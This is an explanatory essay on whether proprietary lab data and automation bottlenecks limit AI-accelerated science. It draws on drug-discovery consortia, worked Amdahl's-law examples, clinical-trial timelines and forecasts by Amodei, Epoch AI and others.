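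Britain's OpenBind has a similar aim. It uses Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator near Oxford that produces intense X-rays, to measure how small molecules sit in proteins and how tightly they bind. It hopes other facilities will join and that together they will eventually solve half a million structures, 25 times as many as the five drug companies used. Its first release, in August 2026, had only 717 new structures, along with an open model, OpenBind-0 (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

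OpenBind also plans to train OpenFold3 on its data, Business Wire reported. Since the drug companies have trained the same model on theirs, someone could compare the two versions on structures that were in neither training set. If the public version matched the private one after training on, say, 20,000 structures, the companies' archives would have no advantage for this task except that they existed first.

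The US Genesis Mission covers much more of science. The Department of Energy runs it to give government laboratories, universities and companies a common platform for data, computing and AI models. In October 2026 the department announced awards for new projects, including one on catalysts that will be led by SLAC, a national laboratory in California. AI will work directly with experiments in that project, according to SLAC (2026). However, partners can share data without publishing it, and the new projects have not yet produced results that bear on the founders' claim.

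In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, released ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters that it trained without running new experiments. It started with an open general-purpose model from the French company Mistral and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 640,000 problems made from existing public measurements. The problems were of 375 kinds, such as designing a molecule that dissolves well or predicting what a reaction will produce. At predicting reaction products, ether0 beat a specialised model that had learned from about ten times as many reactions.

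A different way of training got more out of measurements that had been available for years, which is evidence against the view that public chemistry data are exhausted. But stored answers can be used to reward a model only on questions that somebody has already measured.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The strongest argument for keeping data private is that investors would be unlikely to spend billions on laboratories if competitors could download the results the next day. A single owner can also require consistent records and has data from the failed experiments that papers leave out. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, an industry study, says private data are likely to be cleaner than public data but limited to what interested the company.

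Companies often keep more secret than this argument justifies. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that they are often unwilling to share their libraries of molecules, even when the molecules have failed. They are less protective of safety data. Drug companies shared more than 10,000 safety studies in a European project called eTRANSAFE, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

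Keeping data private mostly harms people other than its owner. Ding points out that before results are released, other laboratories may repeat experiments that have already failed. The A-Lab's public survey of powders took 1,035 reactions. If ten companies each ran it privately, they would need 10,350 reactions to learn the same thing. Outsiders also can't check private data. Chemists could challenge the A-Lab's 2023 discoveries because its X-ray patterns were public. A similar mistake in a private archive could distort the owner's models for years.

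A company working alone also risks bias from its own equipment, which Ding warns can build up each time a laboratory learns from its own results. Federated training exposes a model to other laboratories' data but doesn't make their measurements comparable, which is why MELLODDY treated every assay as a separate task and the OpenFold3 companies spent much effort on common standards.

This creates a difficulty for Periodic's plan to sell AI assistants to aerospace and chip engineers. If Periodic's records describe its own furnaces so closely that they are little use to a rival with different ones, they will also be little use to those engineers. If the records do help the engineers, they would also help competitors, who would then have a strong motive to produce similar records themselves.

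### How soon a rival could catch up

Automation makes that easier. If a laboratory's output grows steadily and doubles every T months, then everything it has ever produced equals

T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

months of work at its current rate. A laboratory that doubles its output every year could therefore be matched in about 17 months by a newcomer with equal capacity. At Recursion's maximum of 2.2 million experiments a week, a hundred million experiments take 45 weeks. The leader would keep working in the meantime, so it could stay ahead, but only by continuing to spend at least as much as its rivals.

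The founders' claims therefore conflict, because the more cheaply and quickly robots can produce data, the less an existing archive protects its owner. A newcomer might not need to repeat every experiment. If it knew which ones had been uninformative, it could skip them and use newer instruments for the rest.

Private models also face competition from open ones. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery company, announced a powerful model of protein interactions but kept it private and published a technical report that gave little help in reproducing it, Scientific American reported. By late May, the researcher Sergey Ovchinnikov said open models had also achieved impressive results on such interactions, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026). Without a direct comparison, it is unclear how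 much of the lead remained. Drug companies fund some of the open models because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

Outsiders can also copy or steal private models and data. Oldenhof and colleagues describe attacks in which someone who can only query a model trains a close copy of it from the answers, which is a risk for any company that sells access. 虎嗅网 reports that hackers who broke into the drug company Novo Nordisk in June took some 700,000 files, including about 407 megabytes of proprietary biochemical training data. The hackers may not have taken all of the training data, but a collection of that size would fit on a memory stick.

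The advantage of owning data should last longest where measurements are slow and automation helps least. 虎嗅网 contrasts Recursion's millions of weekly experiments with functional tests, which show whether a molecule does what it should. People still run these tests largely by hand, at about 300 samples a day, so 2.2 million would take 20 years. Results from long animal studies and clinical trials are even harder to reproduce, and established drug companies hold far more of them than any new autonomous laboratory does.

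## Estimates of how fast experimental science can be automated

Slow measurements make a private archive hard to copy and also limit how quickly AI can speed up science. The two versions of the founders' argument differ on where the delay occurs.

If the strong version of the argument is right, discoveries have to wait until companies have built laboratories and collected large datasets, and both take years. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that the US Department of Energy is paying Ginkgo to build a laboratory with 97 robots, which should be running by 2030. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied Science* that automated laboratories still take a lot of human labour to develop, calibrate and maintain, though agents like those in *Self-Building Labs* may take over some of it. Training can also be slow. If a laboratory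 needs three weeks to score each round of proposals, 100 rounds of reinforcement learning take almost six years, however many proposals it can test at once.

If the weak version is right, general-purpose models can start making discoveries now, and the main delay is the final tests, such as a clinical trial of a drug or an endurance test of an alloy. New data would still save time by improving the proposals that reach those tests.

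### A project of 20 rounds

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of six weeks, and each round consists of three weeks of thinking and three weeks of laboratory work. The project's length in weeks is

R × (t / s + l),

where R is the number of rounds, t the weeks of thinking per round, s the factor by which AI speeds up the thinking, and l the weeks of laboratory work per round.

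| Situation | Weeks per round | Rounds | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 20 | 120 | – |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 3.03 | 20 | 61 | 2 times |
| Better choices also cut the rounds to five | 3.03 | 5 | 15 | 8 times |
| The laboratory also saves a week per round | 2.03 | 5 | 10 | 12 times |

Suppose a project takes 20 rounds, each with three weeks of thinking and three weeks of laboratory work. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the thinking in each round to about five hours, but the project would only go about twice as fast, because 60 weeks of laboratory work would remain. Thinking a million times faster would save just four more days in total. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took.

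Dropping a round saves its laboratory time as well as its thinking time, so choosing experiments well saves more time than thinking fast. Laboratory data might matter most for choosing experiments. Suppose only a model trained on such data can finish a project in five rounds, and that it takes three years to build the laboratory and collect the data. A general-purpose model that starts at once and needs 20 rounds completes a project every 61 weeks. The specialised model completes one every 15 weeks but starts 156 weeks later. If each model does its projects one after another, the fourth project is the first that the specialised model finishes sooner.

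A long final test can eliminate most of the speedup from automation. With a one-year endurance test at the end, the project takes 67 weeks instead of 172, which is 2.6 times as fast. With seven and a half years of clinical trials, it takes 405 weeks instead of 510, which saves only about a fifth of the time.

The overall speed-up therefore depends on how far AI and robots can shorten the physical work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates a speed-up of about 100 times for mainly cognitive tasks and about 25 times for mainly physical ones. If both figures applied to the example, a round would take about a day and the whole project three weeks, even if it still needed all 20 rounds. But part of the evidence for fast physical work comes from robots that run many experiments in parallel, day and night, which produces more results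 per week but not necessarily any one result sooner. A 25-fold increase in the number of experiments is believable, but a 25-fold reduction in the wait between rounds is much less so.

### Delays that more machines can remove

In three weeks of laboratory work, very little time may go to the chemistry itself. Time also goes to waiting for a free instrument, weighing and mixing ingredients, and waiting for suppliers to deliver. In the GPT-5 project, a plate usually needed 20 hours in the incubator, but the whole project took six months.

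Money can remove many of these delays. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a company founded on the idea that AI will accelerate drug discovery. To shorten its timeline, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman credits these changes, not the AI, for the gain in speed. Robots can also work while people sleep, as those in the A-Lab do, according to Scientific American. A laboratory that runs all 168 hours of the week has 4.2 times as many working hours as one that runs for 40, though the gain is smaller for a furnace that chemists already leave on overnight. Researchers without robots can pay to use Ginkgo's remote laboratory, which Béchard reports charges from $39 a run.

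Other delays come from the physical process itself. Meyer notes in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that the A-Lab attempted only 58 materials in 17 days because the time samples need in the furnace can't be shortened. Ageing tests take even longer. A battery that needs two hours to charge and two to discharge takes 167 days to complete 1,000 cycles. A company with 1,000 test machines could compare 1,000 designs in that time, but the extra machines wouldn't make the test any shorter. Engineers can age a battery faster by heating it, but they then have to trust that heat causes the same wear as years of ordinary use.

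Extra machines can sometimes replace rounds, with diminishing returns. Take the earlier example of the alloy that cracks above one of 1,000 possible temperatures, with tests that last a month. With m furnaces, each round can divide the remaining range into m + 1 parts, so the search takes about

log 1,000 / log (m + 1)

rounds. One furnace needs ten rounds, nine furnaces need three, 31 need two and 999 need one. Going from ten months to three takes eight more furnaces, and going from two months to one takes 968 more.

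Scientists can also speed up some experiments by using organisms that grow faster. It takes 30 doublings to grow one cell into a billion. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes, does this in 10 hours, and the sea bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in about five. Human cells that divide once a day need a month. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that faster experiments of this sort, along with better measuring tools, are the way to speed up biology. But many questions about human disease require human cells, and more equipment doesn't make those divide faster.

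In *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, Carroll (2026) predicts that companies will automate laboratory work one task at a time, beginning with tests that scientists run in very large numbers. Carroll expects most other tasks to wait until robots can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs. Carroll's example of such a task, from the first year of a PhD, begins with a bicycle trip to buy a fresh coconut.

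### Materials, cells and patients

The most quoted time estimates for biology come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience.

| Field | Step that takes time | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Heating a mixed powder | An hour at full temperature in the A-Lab's survey, often 12 or 24 hours in published recipes |
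| Cell biology | Growing cells or waiting for a reaction | Days, sometimes weeks |
| Animal studies | Waiting for a disease or treatment to take effect | Months or more |
| Clinical medicine | Following patients | Often years, and decades for some outcomes |

A materials laboratory that completes a round a day can fit 365 rounds into a year. A cell laboratory with two-week rounds can fit 26, and an animal laboratory with three-month rounds can fit four. Of the three, faster thinking therefore helps materials science most, because interpreting a sample can take longer than making it, at least until a product reaches its ageing tests. Mathematics is the extreme case. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) observes that in such fields one result can feed into the next search without an experiment in between. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects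 AI to speed up each discipline at a different rate, depending on how well researchers can remove delays in checking results.

Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to an OpenAI policy paper. Amodei suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would design better drugs and that trials might then take one year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a drug is certain to work, a trial still has to wait for it to take effect in patients' bodies.

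Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, offers a rare chance to check whether better prediction makes trials quick. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, rats whose ovaries have been removed, and 83.7% of final-stage (phase III) trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost of the trials, though the cheap drugs already on sale probably discourage investors as well.

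Amodei is right, however, that a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a bone within three years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 2%, a trial needs about 7,600 people. If the drug lowers it to 0.5%, about 860 are enough. Those 860 would have to be followed for three years, but a company that recruited about 2,600 people would see enough fractures in one year. Follow-up time is therefore less fixed than furnace time, because a trial that counts rare events can be shortened by enrolling more people. A one-year trial would not work if the drug took two years to strengthen bone, or if its side effects appeared late.

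Some of the delay is administrative. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, and industry leaders told Teslo that trial sites there start about twice as fast as those in the United States. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that software that matches patients to trials could shorten recruitment.

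### Slow and noisy feedback

The worked example assumes that every round gives a clear answer, but biomedical experiments often don't. Zitnik describes their feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and argues that AI systems will have to reason across days or months while it arrives.

Noisy measurements slow experiments because scientists have to repeat them. In the first round of the GPT-5 project, the variation was 40%. At that level, a scientist would need about 250 wells of each mixture to have an 80% chance of detecting that one yields 10% more than another. Ginkgo's staff later reduced the variation to 17%, at which about 45 wells of each would be enough. Better pipetting can therefore speed up a search as much as a better model or several times as many robots.

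Delay causes a different problem. When a drug fails after five years, hundreds of earlier choices could be responsible, and a model has to work out which to change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) regards this as the more manageable case, since everyone agrees on what success would be. A new concept or method is harder to judge when its value shows only once other people build on it.

Simulations and predictive models can provide quick answers in the meantime, but Ding warns that unreliable screening can raise the total cost of a search because it sends bad candidates to the laboratory and keeps good ones out. If the system also stores a low predicted score as though it were a failed experiment, a language model may repeatedly receive that score and never propose the candidate for a real test. In a field without reliable simulations, going straight to the laboratory can cost less.

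Ding also proposes a network of laboratories in which some continue experiments or analyse data while others wait for a culture to grow. This would raise the network's output, but the project that needs the culture would still have to wait for it.

### Amodei's forecast

Much of the debate about these limits goes back to Amodei's essay, which asks how much extra intelligence helps once it is plentiful. More pilots are little help to an air force that has run out of planes, and Amodei lists five things that could limit the value of intelligence in a similar way: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, people's reluctance to change laws and habits, and the laws of physics. His point about data resembles the founders' argument. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence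 might help only by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, though, Amodei is more concerned with the quality of the data than the quantity.

The essay nevertheless predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs in millions of copies. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than once, and many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that skill is scarcer than experiments, and that AI could pursue many such discoveries at once. He thinks a hundred years of progress in a single year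 is unlikely, because experiments take time and scientists must repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

This forecast assumes that insight limits the major discoveries. The CRISPR story supports this assumption, but it was chosen in hindsight. It leaves out the equally promising ideas from the 1980s that would have led nowhere, and a model would have to test those as well. The forecast for medicine also assumes that a drug can go through trials in about a year and that a few attempts are enough. If each attempt has to build on the results of the last, three one-year attempts fit easily into a decade, but three 7.5-year attempts take more than 22 years.

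*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) arrives at a similar figure from nearly the opposite assumption. It treats running experiments as routine work that AI can accelerate, and human insight as the part that has to proceed step by step. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 10 times, which would compress a century into ten years. But the limit applies only if the routine work takes no time at all. With the tenfold acceleration of routine work that the paper considers plausible, the total is

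1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 10) ≈ 5.3,

and the century takes 19 years.

Amodei has since put more of the blame on regulators. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that a large increase in AI-designed drugs would overload it. He asks agencies to prepare standards for accepting AI predictions in place of some slow steps, such as safety tests in several animal species. In August, he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, in posts quoted by Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026).

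Amodei's forecast has become bolder since his 2024 essay. There he presented his dates as guesses and allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that doctors might be unable to reverse existing damage from Alzheimer's. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In a November video for investors in Anthropic's share sale, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called such a timetable impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

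### Forecasters who expect physical limits to hold

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, forecasts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030. It argues that AI's own contributions to drug development are unlikely to reach the market by then, because any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. The forecast assumes that current AI trends and current drug regulation will both continue. The assumption about regulation has held up well, since even a reform passed tomorrow would have little time to take effect. The assumption about AI now looks too conservative, because the report said models showed little sign of learning to prove a substantial new theorem without help, and OpenAI's manuscripts have since made that assessment out of date. Faster progress in mathematics makes the gap between digital and physical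 research wider than Epoch AI expected.

Transformer bases its doubts on biology. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell evolve. Finding out whether patients stay free of cancer for five years takes five years. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, adds that no company can measure primate lifespans in bulk, and that robots still can't match the human hand. According to Transformer, machines that can handle wriggling mouse pups are years or even decades away. This view assumes that future scientists will need roughly the same measurements as today's, and where that is true, thinking faster hardly helps.

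Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt the importance of automated research for a different reason. According to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, they argue that research and development has produced only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, so they expect more growth from AI that does ordinary jobs. Their argument is about the economy rather than the pace of discovery, but it fits Carroll's prediction, because the AI that would build and repair laboratories cheaply would also do the work of plumbers and electricians.

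### Forecasters who expect AI to redesign the experiments

Others expect robots to overcome physical limits. Semafor published a forecast in July 2026 that humanoid robots with dexterous hands will take over jobs such as handling mice and slicing tissue in the coming years. Every laboratory could then run 24 hours a day, with AI agents planning experiments, carrying them out, analysing the results and starting the next ones. The forecast depends on progress in robotics. Automation of this kind would remove the staffing delays, along with Carroll's long tail, but cell growth and patient follow-up would take as long as they do now.

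A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's 2024 essay, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes. The commenter assumes that AI will become far more capable than the systems in the essay. Amodei partly agrees about the bottlenecks, since he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

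AlphaFold shows that a calculation can replace a slow measurement. But it needed a large archive of measured protein structures, and medicine has no comparable archive of how diseases progress in living people. A model could help create one, though the data would have to come from trials that run at today's speed.

The most valuable shortcut in medicine would probably be a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts a later outcome. If a blood test at six months could predict whether patients would stay free of cancer for five years, three successive trials would take 18 months instead of 15 years. To show that the test works, researchers need patients for whom they know both the early result and the later outcome. They can follow new patients for five years or use samples and records from finished trials.

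The effort to get bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay to a long, opaque regulatory process and to how few people would pay for a result that every company could use, rather than to the science. The trial data already existed, but they were scattered among the companies that had run the trials.
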